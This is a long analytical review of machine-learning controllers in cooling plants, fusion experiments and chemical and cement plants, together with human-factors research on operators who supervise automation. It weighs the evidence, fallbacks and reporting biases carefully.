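The learned controller ran for one day, and the researchers compared it with a week of PID control. They used only the periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets, about 74 per cent of the data for each system, and grouped these periods by water temperature and server load. The table gives the average cost of power and water in arbitrary units.

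| Incoming water | Server load | PID | Learned MPC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All conditions | | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

PID was cheaper when the floor was easiest to cool. The 18 per cent overall saving was calculated with the simplified cost formula that the MPC was minimising. In money, the saving was 6 per cent, or about 9 per cent when the controller regulated the air temperature at the servers instead of at the cooling units. The comparison leaves out the quarter of the data in which conditions were off target, which a safety engineer would want to examine first.

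The trial also showed the value of deliberate variation in the training data. A second model, fitted to a week of ordinary PID data, held the targets less accurately than the first and cost 7 per cent more under comparable conditions, even though it had 56 times as much data. Lazic and colleagues concluded that a precise estimate of the savings would need longer experiments.

### Three months at two chiller plants

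Four years later, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane reported a longer comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites had chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning. The baseline was Trane's rule-based controller. Engineers had tuned it while preparing for the trial, so it was probably better than the controller at an average plant.

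The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. A week has an odd number of days, so under strict alternation each controller runs on each day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This design was much stronger than comparing one day with a different week.

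Every five minutes, the learned controller evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks forecast the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 quantities with limits, such as temperatures and flows. The controller discarded combinations likely to break a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. Another 59 limits applied to the settings themselves and allowed no exceptions. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers to run, because changing that number has effects that last for hours.

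The building's management system checked every command from the learned controller and could change it. If no safe choice remained, the conventional controller took over, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The learned controller saved about 9 per cent of the energy at the campus and 13 per cent at the other site. In one trial, it broke limits about as often as the conventional controller. It saved most in cool weather at low load and least when the equipment was near capacity. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so the annual saving could be lower at a site with a long, hot summer.

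Early models' predictions did not depend on the controller's own settings, because the rule-based controller had hardly varied many of them. The team therefore selected the model's inputs by hand and trained only on data from learned operation, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. The limits placed on the learned controller sometimes conflicted, leaving no permissible setting. The engineers relaxed some of these limits, as well as others that had stopped the learned controller from doing what the rule-based one already did. They also fixed software during the trial. The savings therefore reflect the work of a specialist team as well as the algorithm.

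The 2026 survey describes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The algorithm resembled one Google had used to cool its own data centres. The evidence from those data centres comes from routine operation.

### Steering a plasma away from a tearing instability

The cooling trials used forecasts mainly to save energy. A trial on the DIII-D fusion machine in San Diego tested whether a learned controller could prevent tearing instabilities. DIII-D is a tokamak, which holds a ring of hot plasma in a magnetic field. In a tearing instability, the magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break and rejoin as separate islands, and energy escapes. The plasma may then collapse, which is called a disruption. Even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction. Operators can try to suppress the islands once they form, but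 under the conditions planned for ITER the plasma often disrupts before they succeed.

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) first trained a neural network to forecast the instability. The network uses plasma profiles and actuator settings to compute a "tearability" between 0 and 1 for 25 milliseconds ahead. Its training data came from past discharges (individual runs of the machine) in which magnetic sensors had recorded whether the plasma tore.

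They then used the forecaster as a simulator to train a second network, the controller. It observed five profiles: electron density, electron temperature, rotation, pressure and the winding of the magnetic field. Its reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k,\\ k-T & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is the normalised plasma pressure, $T$ is the tearability and $k$ is a threshold, with both forecasts looking 25 milliseconds ahead. Higher pressure gives more fusion power but can bring on tearing. With $k=0.5$ and a pressure of 2, a tearability of 0.49 earns a reward of 2, while 0.51 earns −0.01. Training therefore favours raising the pressure until the forecast is just below the threshold.

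The learned controller set targets for the total power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and for the plasma's triangularity, which describes how D-shaped its cross-section is. The machine's existing control system turned these targets into commands for eight beams and the magnetic coils, so the learned controller acted as a supervisor. In an earlier experiment, described in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), a learned controller commanded the full set of control coils directly.

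| Discharge | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tore at 2.6 s, disrupted at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned, threshold 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, disrupted |
| 193280 | Learned, threshold 0.5 | Reached the planned end |
| 193281 | Learned, threshold 0.7 | Reached the planned end |
| 193282 | Learned, with radio-frequency heating added | Lost control of the plasma current for an unrelated reason, later disrupted |

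### How the researchers judged avoidance

Part of Seo and colleagues' evidence is that the discharges with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 lasted until their planned end without a disruptive instability. They also ran the forecaster over the recorded data. It would have given up to 200 milliseconds' warning in the unstable reference discharge, 193273. In discharge 193280, predicted tearability stayed just below 0.5 throughout.

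That second result is weak evidence that the controller prevented anything, because the controller was trained to keep this same forecast below 0.5. If the forecaster had a systematic error, it would affect both the controller and the check. Reaching the planned end is independent evidence, but nobody can know what 193280 would have done under conventional control.

Every earlier discharge in the session except the low-pressure reference had disrupted, so luck is a less likely explanation. However, the comparison is biased towards the learned controller, because the earlier group includes discharges that tore before the controller had started, and a plasma had to survive until then to count as controlled.

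The baseline was also weak, because the conventional controller was designed to hold a pressure and had no information about tearing. Lowering its pressure target to 1.7 was enough to keep the plasma stable. Discharge 193280 achieved a higher pressure, added up over time, than that stable discharge, which is a more useful finding. The control decisions within a discharge are not independent tests, because they all concern the same plasma on the same hardware. The researchers nevertheless argue that each discharge should count for more than one data point because it contains many such decisions.

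The most cautious setting, a threshold of 0.2, failed. The controller kept cutting beam power to keep the forecast low. The forecaster predicted the final instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, which was early enough, but the beams were already at their minimum power and the controller could not cut them further. Engineers had set that minimum to keep the plasma from losing its good confinement, but the simulator used for training did not include this limit.

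### Later experiments on the same machine

*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an 11-discharge experiment that did not adjust the beams and instead used microwaves to drive current where the islands would form. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) explains the rule, under which, for example, one microwave source turns towards that region when the forecast probability of tearing rises above 10 per cent, and a second follows at 20 per cent.

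Three discharges with this control had no tearing under conditions that had made the uncontrolled reference unstable. One of them differed from the reference only in where the microwaves pointed, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the 2024 trial. However, all three came at the end of the session, and a tokamak's behaviour can change during a day. Alternating controlled and uncontrolled discharges would have solved this problem. The experiment's "82% success rate" is the share of discharges forecast correctly (nine of 11), not the share in which an instability was prevented. In the other two, the tearing was triggered by a different instability, which the model could not account for.

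A reanalysis, *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026), detected renewed tearing activity in one of the three discharges at 3.4 seconds. It also found activity in the reference discharge at 2.0 seconds, before the forecaster's warning at 2.3 seconds, so the warning may have been partly an early detection. When Farre-Kaga and colleagues labelled their training data, they counted a tearing mode only if the magnetic signal exceeded 12 gauss for 50 milliseconds. Weaker activity would not have counted, so the number of instabilities "avoided" depends on that definition.

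Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, criticise earlier methods, including the 2024 controller, for cutting beam power, which reduces energy output, and for adding torque, which is hard to do in a large machine. Only the first criticism fits the 2024 trial well, because its researchers capped the torque at a low level. Sonker and colleagues instead chose a fixed microwave aim before each discharge and updated a statistical model between discharges. They did this because their neural-network simulator often made significant errors, largely due to the machine's changing condition.

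Four of the eight live discharges were stable, a reported 117 per cent improvement on past discharges with the same configuration. That implies an earlier success rate of about 23 per cent. If the true rate had not changed, eight independent attempts would still produce four or more successes about 9 per cent of the time.

Rothstein and colleagues note that most learned controllers in fusion have been stand-alone demonstrations. Their shared control software checks the sensors, limits every command and sends no command when an essential input is faulty. They acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

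### Rare events, wear and retraining

The controllers alternated for three months, so each ran for about 45 days per site. The learned controller ran for at most 90 days across both chiller plants. A fault that occurs on average once in five years of operation would have about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in that time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fault is rarer than once in five years would take about 15 years of fault-free operation, at one plant or in total across many similar plants.

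Engineers can create rare faults in a simulator, but the simulator may omit conditions that matter on the real plant. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, report a 22 per cent improvement in a simulated data centre over the simulator's built-in controller. This is little evidence of how the learned controller would compare with a well-tuned baseline at a live site. In the Indiana house, the thermostat and the controllers used sensors in different places, so heating often stopped earlier than planned. Even a procedure like DEPLOY-RL, which deliberately adds faults to its simulations, can include only the problems engineers know about.

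Short trials also reveal little about wear. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose performance over months or years as deposits build up, then improve at once after cleaning. The temperature sensors also drifted, and recalibrating them caused a sudden jump in the readings. A controller trained before such a change may respond badly after it, and a trial that ends before the change cannot detect the problem.

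The team retrained the chiller plants' model every day, which further limits the conclusions. No single version produced the 9 and 13 per cent savings, so the trial tested a procedure for producing controllers, and a later version could still be worse. The team therefore checked new models against a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy that two chillers use when one would be enough. The combined score on these checks became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a model. The team was willing to accept larger average forecast errors if the model correctly predicted the effects of its own actions.

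## Plants that run under learned control

Learned controllers now run parts of chemical plants, cement works and data centres in daily production. Some of these plants have used them for years, whereas most trials last days or weeks. But most accounts come from the companies that built or use the systems, and few include a comparison as careful as the alternating-day comparison at the chiller plants.

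### Two valves on a butadiene column

In early 2022, JSR and Yokogawa put a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, under the control of reinforcement learning. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves regulate how much waste heat reaches the reboiler. Opening them wider saves steam, but a poor adjustment disturbs the liquid level and can spoil the product. Sudden rain or snow also changes the right setting. According to Yokogawa, the plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with PID and more advanced control, so operators had to set them by hand.

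The software took over control work that people had been doing, not the work of a PID loop. Keiichiro Kobuchi (小渕, 2025), in *YOKOGAWAのAI技術と省エネルギー*, slides on Yokogawa's AI and energy saving, stresses that the technology does not replace conventional control. PID and advanced controllers still run other parts of the same column, and the learned controller has to accommodate them.

Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the algorithm learned its control rule in that simulator. The engineers then checked the rule against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. This check could show which valve positions the software would have chosen, but not how the column would have responded to them. Next, operators entered the software's values into the control system by hand, and experienced operators judged whether the values were satisfactory.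 The software took direct control of the valves in January 2022, 17 months after the project began.

The controller sometimes moved the valves in ways that the operators had never considered. During the 35-day test, they phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it. Yokogawa announced in 2022 that "basically, no human intervention was required", which can still be true because asking to stop the controller is not itself an intervention. But the calls suggest that some operators were unsure of their authority to switch it off, and they may not have time to ask during a fast process upset.

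The production team says it is simple to stop the AI and fall back to normal operation. In normal operation, operators set these two valves by hand, which they practise less the longer the software runs.

ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's rubber business, officially adopted the system after about another year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The baseline is the steam operators had used to hold the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column consumed. If it was half, the column's total steam use fell by 20 per cent.

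Kobuchi's slides show how energy comparisons can mislead. Staff at Yokogawa's own Komagane factory first judged their energy-saving work by how much gas the factory burned. When they adjusted gas use for operating conditions and air temperature, they reached the opposite conclusion. Yokogawa does not say whether it made a similar adjustment to the 40 per cent saving. An adjustment probably wouldn't erase such a large saving, but it could change its size considerably.

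Yokogawa also reports that the system ran for the year without problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. A year without faults rules out roughly weekly faults, but at 95 per cent confidence it is still consistent with an average of up to three faults a year.

The evidence on robustness is harder to interpret. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later account describes a new version, revised with data from the first run, that began operating in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. If both passages concern the same shutdown, they conflict. Successful control of the modified plant would be evidence of robustness only if the model was unchanged, since success with a revised model would instead be evidence of good maintenance.

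The software keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the production team would like to narrow that to about 2 per cent. The team is building a new model and can return to the current one if the new one performs poorly.

Plant staff still set the target level, but the people who design the training now make some of the judgements that the supervisor used to make. Operators used to weigh steam against quality whenever they adjusted a valve. In reinforcement learning, the designers fix that trade-off in advance when they define the reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. An operator who disagrees with the trade-off during a night shift may have no option except to switch the software off.

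### From one column to a standard function

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, as Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports. Several learned controllers, trained on a simulator with the same algorithm, directly operate the unit that removes acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with a solution of amines, which absorb the acid gases, and then heats the solution with steam so it can absorb more.

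In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa's president said the results had exceeded expectations, although a detailed evaluation was still under way. A unit can also save amine and steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly, so the purity of the treated gas matters as much as these savings, but the initial results do not include it.

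When several controllers run one unit, each one's commands disturb the others, so controllers that are stable separately can become unstable together. The companies introduced the system in three phases, adding sections until it ran the core process, so the engineers could look for harmful interactions while conventional controllers still ran part of the unit.

On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling this kind of learned control as a catalogue product. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (Yokogawa, 2026) announced a new version of CENTUM, the control system used at both plants, with AI functions as standard. According to *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an article written by AI agents and published without human review, the learned controller is now a block inside the field control station, the computer that runs the PID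 loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop.

This makes a learned controller easier to connect, but each plant still needs a simulator, a reward and an evaluation. Le Fil IA reports that the plant's owner evaluates the model before start-up. It also reports that more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been installed since 1975, which indicates the size of the potential market, not the number of plants that use learned control.

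Although the display is familiar, the phone calls at Yokkaichi show that experienced operators could not always explain the learned controller's commands from the error on the screen, as they usually can with a PID controller. Because the learned controller and the PID loops share a station, a hardware fault could disable both. If the learned controller ran on a separate computer, that computer could fail without stopping the PID loops.

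The new version can also estimate a concentration or a product's quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and show how much each measurement contributed to the estimate. This would be useful where laboratory results take hours. However, if a plant lets the learned controller act on the estimate, errors in the learned model that produces it become errors in the controller's input.

Yokogawa plans to go further, first by having CENTUM show operators future scenarios, and later by having the system control the plant autonomously. At that later stage, it is meant to return the plant to a steady state even in unforeseen situations. The Yokkaichi results provide little support for this last aim, since the reported year had no problems that the software had to recover from.

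### Petuum's cement plants

By 2020, two large cement works were using Petuum's system. Zou and colleagues explain in unusual detail what can go wrong before forecasting begins.

Petuum and the customer first agree which measurements the software will use and what range each should stay in. The software checks new readings against these ranges in every cycle and rejects a batch from a sensor if more than a quarter of the readings look broken. In one example, the model does not use a batch because 8 of its 12 readings fall outside the sensor's plausible range. Control settings may change only in small steps.

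A separate cleaning stage replaces outliers with the last normal value. On 3 August, a signal rose into the 80s, well within its expected range. The cleaning stage still removed the readings as outliers, because Petuum had trained it on data from June, when the signal mostly stayed around 60 and never exceeded 70. The model then forecast very poorly for hours. Petuum found the fault during validation, before deployment.

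In predictive control, it is particularly harmful for software to replace a signal outside its usual range with the last normal value. The signal may be the first sign of a change that the model should respond to, and the substitution hides that change from the model.

A lost connection can have the same effect. The software fills gaps between readings with the most recent value unless the customer prefers another method. Zou and colleagues show a case in which network errors interrupted the data for hours. If the software filled that gap with the last value, the plant would appear to be running steadily. A limit on the age of each reading would detect the problem, but a check on the permitted range would miss it if the last value was normal.

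Petuum could not let an unfinished model control a customer's plant, so its engineers used what they call one-step validation. They gave the model recorded data and checked at each moment whether its recommendation went in the right direction. For example, whenever one signal exceeded its upper limit of 5,050, the model recommended lowering it.

Such a test can catch a model that has cause and effect reversed, but it cannot establish stability. The reactive controller on the delayed tank would pass even at gains that make it unstable, because it always pushes against the current deviation. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that one-step validation cannot replace a test of cumulative effects, so they also ran the model at the plant in advisory mode and compared it with the existing system before switching to automatic mode. They describe this last stage as taking only "a very short amount of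 time", which leaves little chance that it included a seasonal change like the one between June and August.

The clearest example of the fallback is the vertical mill, a grinder whose body can vibrate dangerously. Causes of the vibration include failing grout and distorted steel, and the model lacks the data to predict them all. When vibration exceeds 0.45 (the paper gives no unit), the system enters what Petuum calls survival mode. It then follows rules from the customer's experts that keep the feed rate near its lowest permitted level, because a mill with less material in it vibrates less.

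The rule responds to vibration that a sensor has already measured, so Petuum's proactive system depends on reactive control to handle its most dangerous known failure. This fits the paper's argument that giving a model full control would be unwise. The rule therefore protects only against faults that leave enough time to respond between the first strong vibration and any damage.

### Google's data centres

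In 2016, Google and DeepMind developed software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly. According to Packt Hub, the recommendations had required too much effort and supervision from operators. The automatic system makes a decision every five minutes, so approving each one would require 288 approvals a day.

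The software works much like the later controller at the two chiller plants. According to ITWeb, it uses readings from thousands of sensors and neural-network forecasts to choose the most economical combination of actions within its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen actions, and operators supervise. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* adds that networks forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the cooling within its operating limits. The system had eight safety mechanisms in all, according to ITOps Times.

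The local check matters because the software runs in the cloud. A bad temperature forecast could cause the software to rate a harmful action as safe, and a broken connection could leave a site without new commands. The local system needs to handle either case without the model.

MacSurfer reports that machine learning cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent, and that automatic control brought an improvement of 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after nine months. These figures may have different baselines, so they do not show that automatic control performed worse than advice. Google expected further gains as the system collected more data. But weather and server load would also have changed over the nine months, and the savings at the chiller plants depended on both, so learning may account for only part of the increase.

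The 2018 figures cover only the system's first months, so they do not show how Google's cooling performs today. The best later evidence on this approach is the savings of 9 and 13 per cent at the chiller plants. These may be smaller than the 2018 figures partly because engineers had tuned the conventional controller for that trial.

### Advice at Evonik Oxeno

Some companies still prefer advisory mode. Evonik's *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026) describes COMPAS, a system that the company's Oxeno business uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One application is the production of 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy to separate from very similar molecules. COMPAS shows its recommendations on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision.

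Evonik's engineers built a physical simulation of the plant, validated it against operating data and used it to calculate more than a million operating scenarios. They then trained models to reproduce the results, rather than training them directly on the plant's history, because past data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in. A calculation that used to take hours now gives a recommendation within seconds.

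This method avoids the ambiguity of closed-loop data because engineers can vary each setting in the simulation independently. However, any error in the simulation affects all million scenarios. Operating data can reveal such errors mainly under conditions in which the plant has run, so the recommendations are least certain where they depart furthest from normal practice.

Evonik reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 per cent in the first applications and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 per cent. It hopes for long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent. The 6 per cent reduction resulted from both the software's recommendations and the operators' decisions about which to follow. If operators rejected half the recommendations, following all of them might save more, or it might show that the operators were right to reject them. A record of which recommendations operators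 rejected, and why, would help to decide whether automatic mode is worth the risk.

### How much the models replaced

| Plant | Part the model took over | Check or fallback | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, butadiene column | Controller for two valves, previously operators | Manual control; interlocks stay active | 40% less steam for holding the level |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Control of the acid gas removal unit | Safety functions of the existing control system | 10–15% less amine and steam, before detailed evaluation |
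| Petuum, cement works | Mainly the supervisor | Expert rules when readings leave their bounds | No measured comparison |
| Google, data centres | Mainly the supervisor | Local system verifies actions; operators supervise | Improvement rising from 12% to about 30% |
| Evonik Oxeno, 1-butene | Neither; it advises the operator | Operator decides | About 6% less steam per unit of product |

Each of these plants gave a model only part of the control loop. At Petuum's and Google's sites, the software mostly chose what conventional equipment should do. At Yokkaichi, it moved two valves directly, while existing controllers ran the rest of the column. Zou and colleagues state that predictions can take over functions in both the supervisor and the controller. This is true of the industry as a whole, but individual plants have used predictions much more selectively.

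Yokkaichi is the best case for learned control, because the software did a job that the plant had failed to automate by other means. This does not show that only machine learning could have done it. The project had a purpose-built simulator, a government subsidy and a year and a half of work by specialists from two companies. Comparing the software with a new attempt at model predictive control (MPC), given the same simulator and the same amount of work, would be fairer than comparing it with the plant's earlier attempts or manual control.

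The cases also differ in what an operator has to do when the model stops. At Evonik, the operator already makes every decision. Petuum's rules take over automatically and move the mill to a gentler state. At Yokkaichi, people have to resume a demanding manual task, possibly in the same bad weather that caused the trouble. A plant considering direct valve control could make this easier by developing a simple automatic fallback that holds the level safely and ignores energy use.

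### What the published results leave out

Published savings can overstate the average because companies have more reason to publicise successful installations than abandoned ones. Suppose many plants install learned controllers with an average true saving of 5 per cent, and site differences and measurement errors give the measured savings a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only plants with a measured saving above 10 per cent publish, and all of them report their measurements accurately, about three in ten will publish. Their average will be about 16 per cent, more than three times the true figure.

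The failure rate of industrial projects is uncertain. Zou and colleagues cite a 2018 Gartner survey reporting that 85 per cent of AI projects failed, but that figure covers AI projects in general and is weak evidence about controllers in 2026.

Results can also mislead if they cover only the hours when the learned controller was running. Suppose a plant uses 100 units of steam an hour in calm weather, which prevails 80 per cent of the time, and 150 in storms, for an average of 110. If operators switch the controller off in every storm, its average will be 100 even if it saves nothing, which looks like a saving of 9 per cent. The 35-day run at Yokkaichi avoided this problem because it was continuous. For a system in routine use, the share of hours spent in automatic mode is as important as the saving.

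Operators' interventions are another useful measure, particularly those that prevented a problem. Reported stable quality may be due to a good controller or to alert operators who often correct a poor one. The number of interventions alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, because operators may also interrupt a controller that is working well or hesitate to interrupt one that isn't. The phone calls at Yokkaichi became public through an interview with the production team. Yokogawa did not mention them in its 2022 announcement, which stated that the software needed only monitoring.

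## Experiments and surveys on the people who supervise automatic control

Several plants in the previous section rely on operators to catch a learned controller's mistakes. Psychologists were studying this job decades before machine learning reached control rooms, and they have found good reasons to doubt that people do it well. However, many of the experiments used students and simple tasks, and the few with professional crews had more favourable results.

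### Do people only react?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites several studies in which operators moved a process to a new level. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible, and the process moved smoothly and quickly to the new value. With inexperienced operators, it oscillated around the target. To avoid the oscillation, an operator has to know beforehand roughly how far the process will move and how long it will take. This research does not support the claim that people usually react only after an outcome has appeared, which Zou and colleagues give as one reason for proactive software.

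Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. According to Bainbridge, they kept in mind predictions and decisions that would be useful later, rather than the raw readings.

Operators also anticipate trouble by leaving a margin. Ian Nimmo, in a 2007 column for the trade outlet Control Global, complains that they hold a process back from its full potential because it is more comfortable and less stressful to run that way. Some of the savings from advanced control therefore come from reducing this margin. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that human variability is an asset, and that few of the usual remedies for human error would work without it. This is an argument about how to design work, and a plant would still have to measure whether its operators' margin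 is worth the lost production.

Software also has advantages. Bainbridge accepts that a computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. Delays are hard for people because they have to remember which of their corrections have not yet taken effect, whereas a predictive controller adds up those pending corrections.

Two valves that affect the same measurements are even harder to control. Suppose opening valve A by one point raises the level by 1 and the temperature by 0.8, while opening valve B by one point raises the level by 0.8 and the temperature by 1. An operator wants to lower the level by 1 and keep the temperature where it is. Closing A by one point corrects the level but lowers the temperature by 0.8. Opening B to restore the temperature then raises the level by 0.64. Each pair of moves leaves 64 per cent of the error,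 so removing about 90 per cent of it takes ten moves. If the operator waits ten minutes after each move to see the effect, the correction takes 100 minutes. Software with an accurate model would close A by 2.8 points and open B by 2.2 at the same time. An experienced operator could learn that combination, but would have to learn another if the valves' effects changed with the feed or the weather.

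### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge starts with the designer, who may regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems, and they leave operators with whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

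Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over from an automatic controller, so taking over needs more skill than ordinary operation. But manual skill fades without practice, especially the finer parts, such as the sense of how far to move a valve and when. A former expert who has spent years watching may control the process like a beginner and set it oscillating. The operator will then find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from the original fault or from their own correction.

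Taking over from an automatic controller also requires knowledge of the process. People recall what they use often, and in Bainbridge's view they acquire this knowledge only by controlling a process and seeing the results. The first automated plants could draw on operators who had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. Even an expert needs time to work out the plant's present state. An operator can spend half an hour on this before a shift, but not when an immediate response is needed.

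Monitoring is no easier, and laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

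A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Even an attentive operator cannot follow each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She suggests that if people must check the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Learned controllers mostly do not work this way, and Lawrence and colleagues list interpretability among the common challenges of purely data-driven methods.

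Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a pipe is slowly blocking, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour and the flow stays on target. The flow shows no trend until the valve is fully open and can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to watch for unusual movements and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

Her last irony concerns money. The most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

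*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on selected studies, and some steps are less well supported than others. The studies of experienced and inexperienced operators compared different people, so they do not show how quickly one person's skill fades. Bainbridge also notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. At a plant with many badly tuned loops, skill loss may therefore be a smaller problem than the poor tuning.

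### Taking over when automation fails

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that gives advice by applying stored rules, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

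Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020). Their 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. In the table, +1 would mean that a measure rose with every step towards more automation, and −1 that it fell with every step.

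| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Performance after a breakdown got worse much more consistently, with a correlation of −0.90, when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A learned controller that recommends a set point is already selecting an action, even in advisory mode, whereas one that only displays a forecast is not. But the −0.90 comes from just two experiments, so it is weak evidence for a design rule.

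All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants, so the results may not carry over to professional crews. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear.

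Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment never failed. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief equipment, and the failure was a valve that would not close. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked crews which readings were important, not what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The crews did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Even so, Wickens and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the effect occurs in complex workplaces.

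The reply is convincing about what the nuclear experiment tested, but that test is still useful. It suggests that good automation need not stop professionals from handling a fault in the plant. It provides little evidence about whether they would notice that the automation itself was wrong, which they would need to do in a plant with a learned controller.

Automation may help people think ahead in some emergencies. In a study that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot than when flying by hand if conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply if the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot may have helped in those emergencies by freeing them from flying by hand.

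### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The first group had ordinary alarms, the second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and the third also had on-screen procedures. The fourth had all of this and AI support that detected a fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the recovery steps.

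Every participant faced three faults. In two of them, problems with the nitrogen supply threatened the pressure in a methanol tank. In the third, the reactor was at risk of overheating while alarms flooded the screen. The participant had to keep the reactor running until the 18th minute, when a colleague in the field was supposed to have fixed the cooling.

Participants with AI support reacted and recovered faster in both tank scenarios than the group with only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. They also triggered fewer alarms. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference in the main comparison was that the group with AI support acknowledged more alarms. The two groups' error rates did not differ significantly in any scenario. Filtering the alarms, a far simpler measure, reduced errors in the flood compared with ordinary alarms.

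That last result, for filtered alarms, is weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.034, and the paper reports nearly 100 comparisons between groups, so about five would look significant by chance. The faster reactions in the tank scenarios are much too clear to be due to chance.

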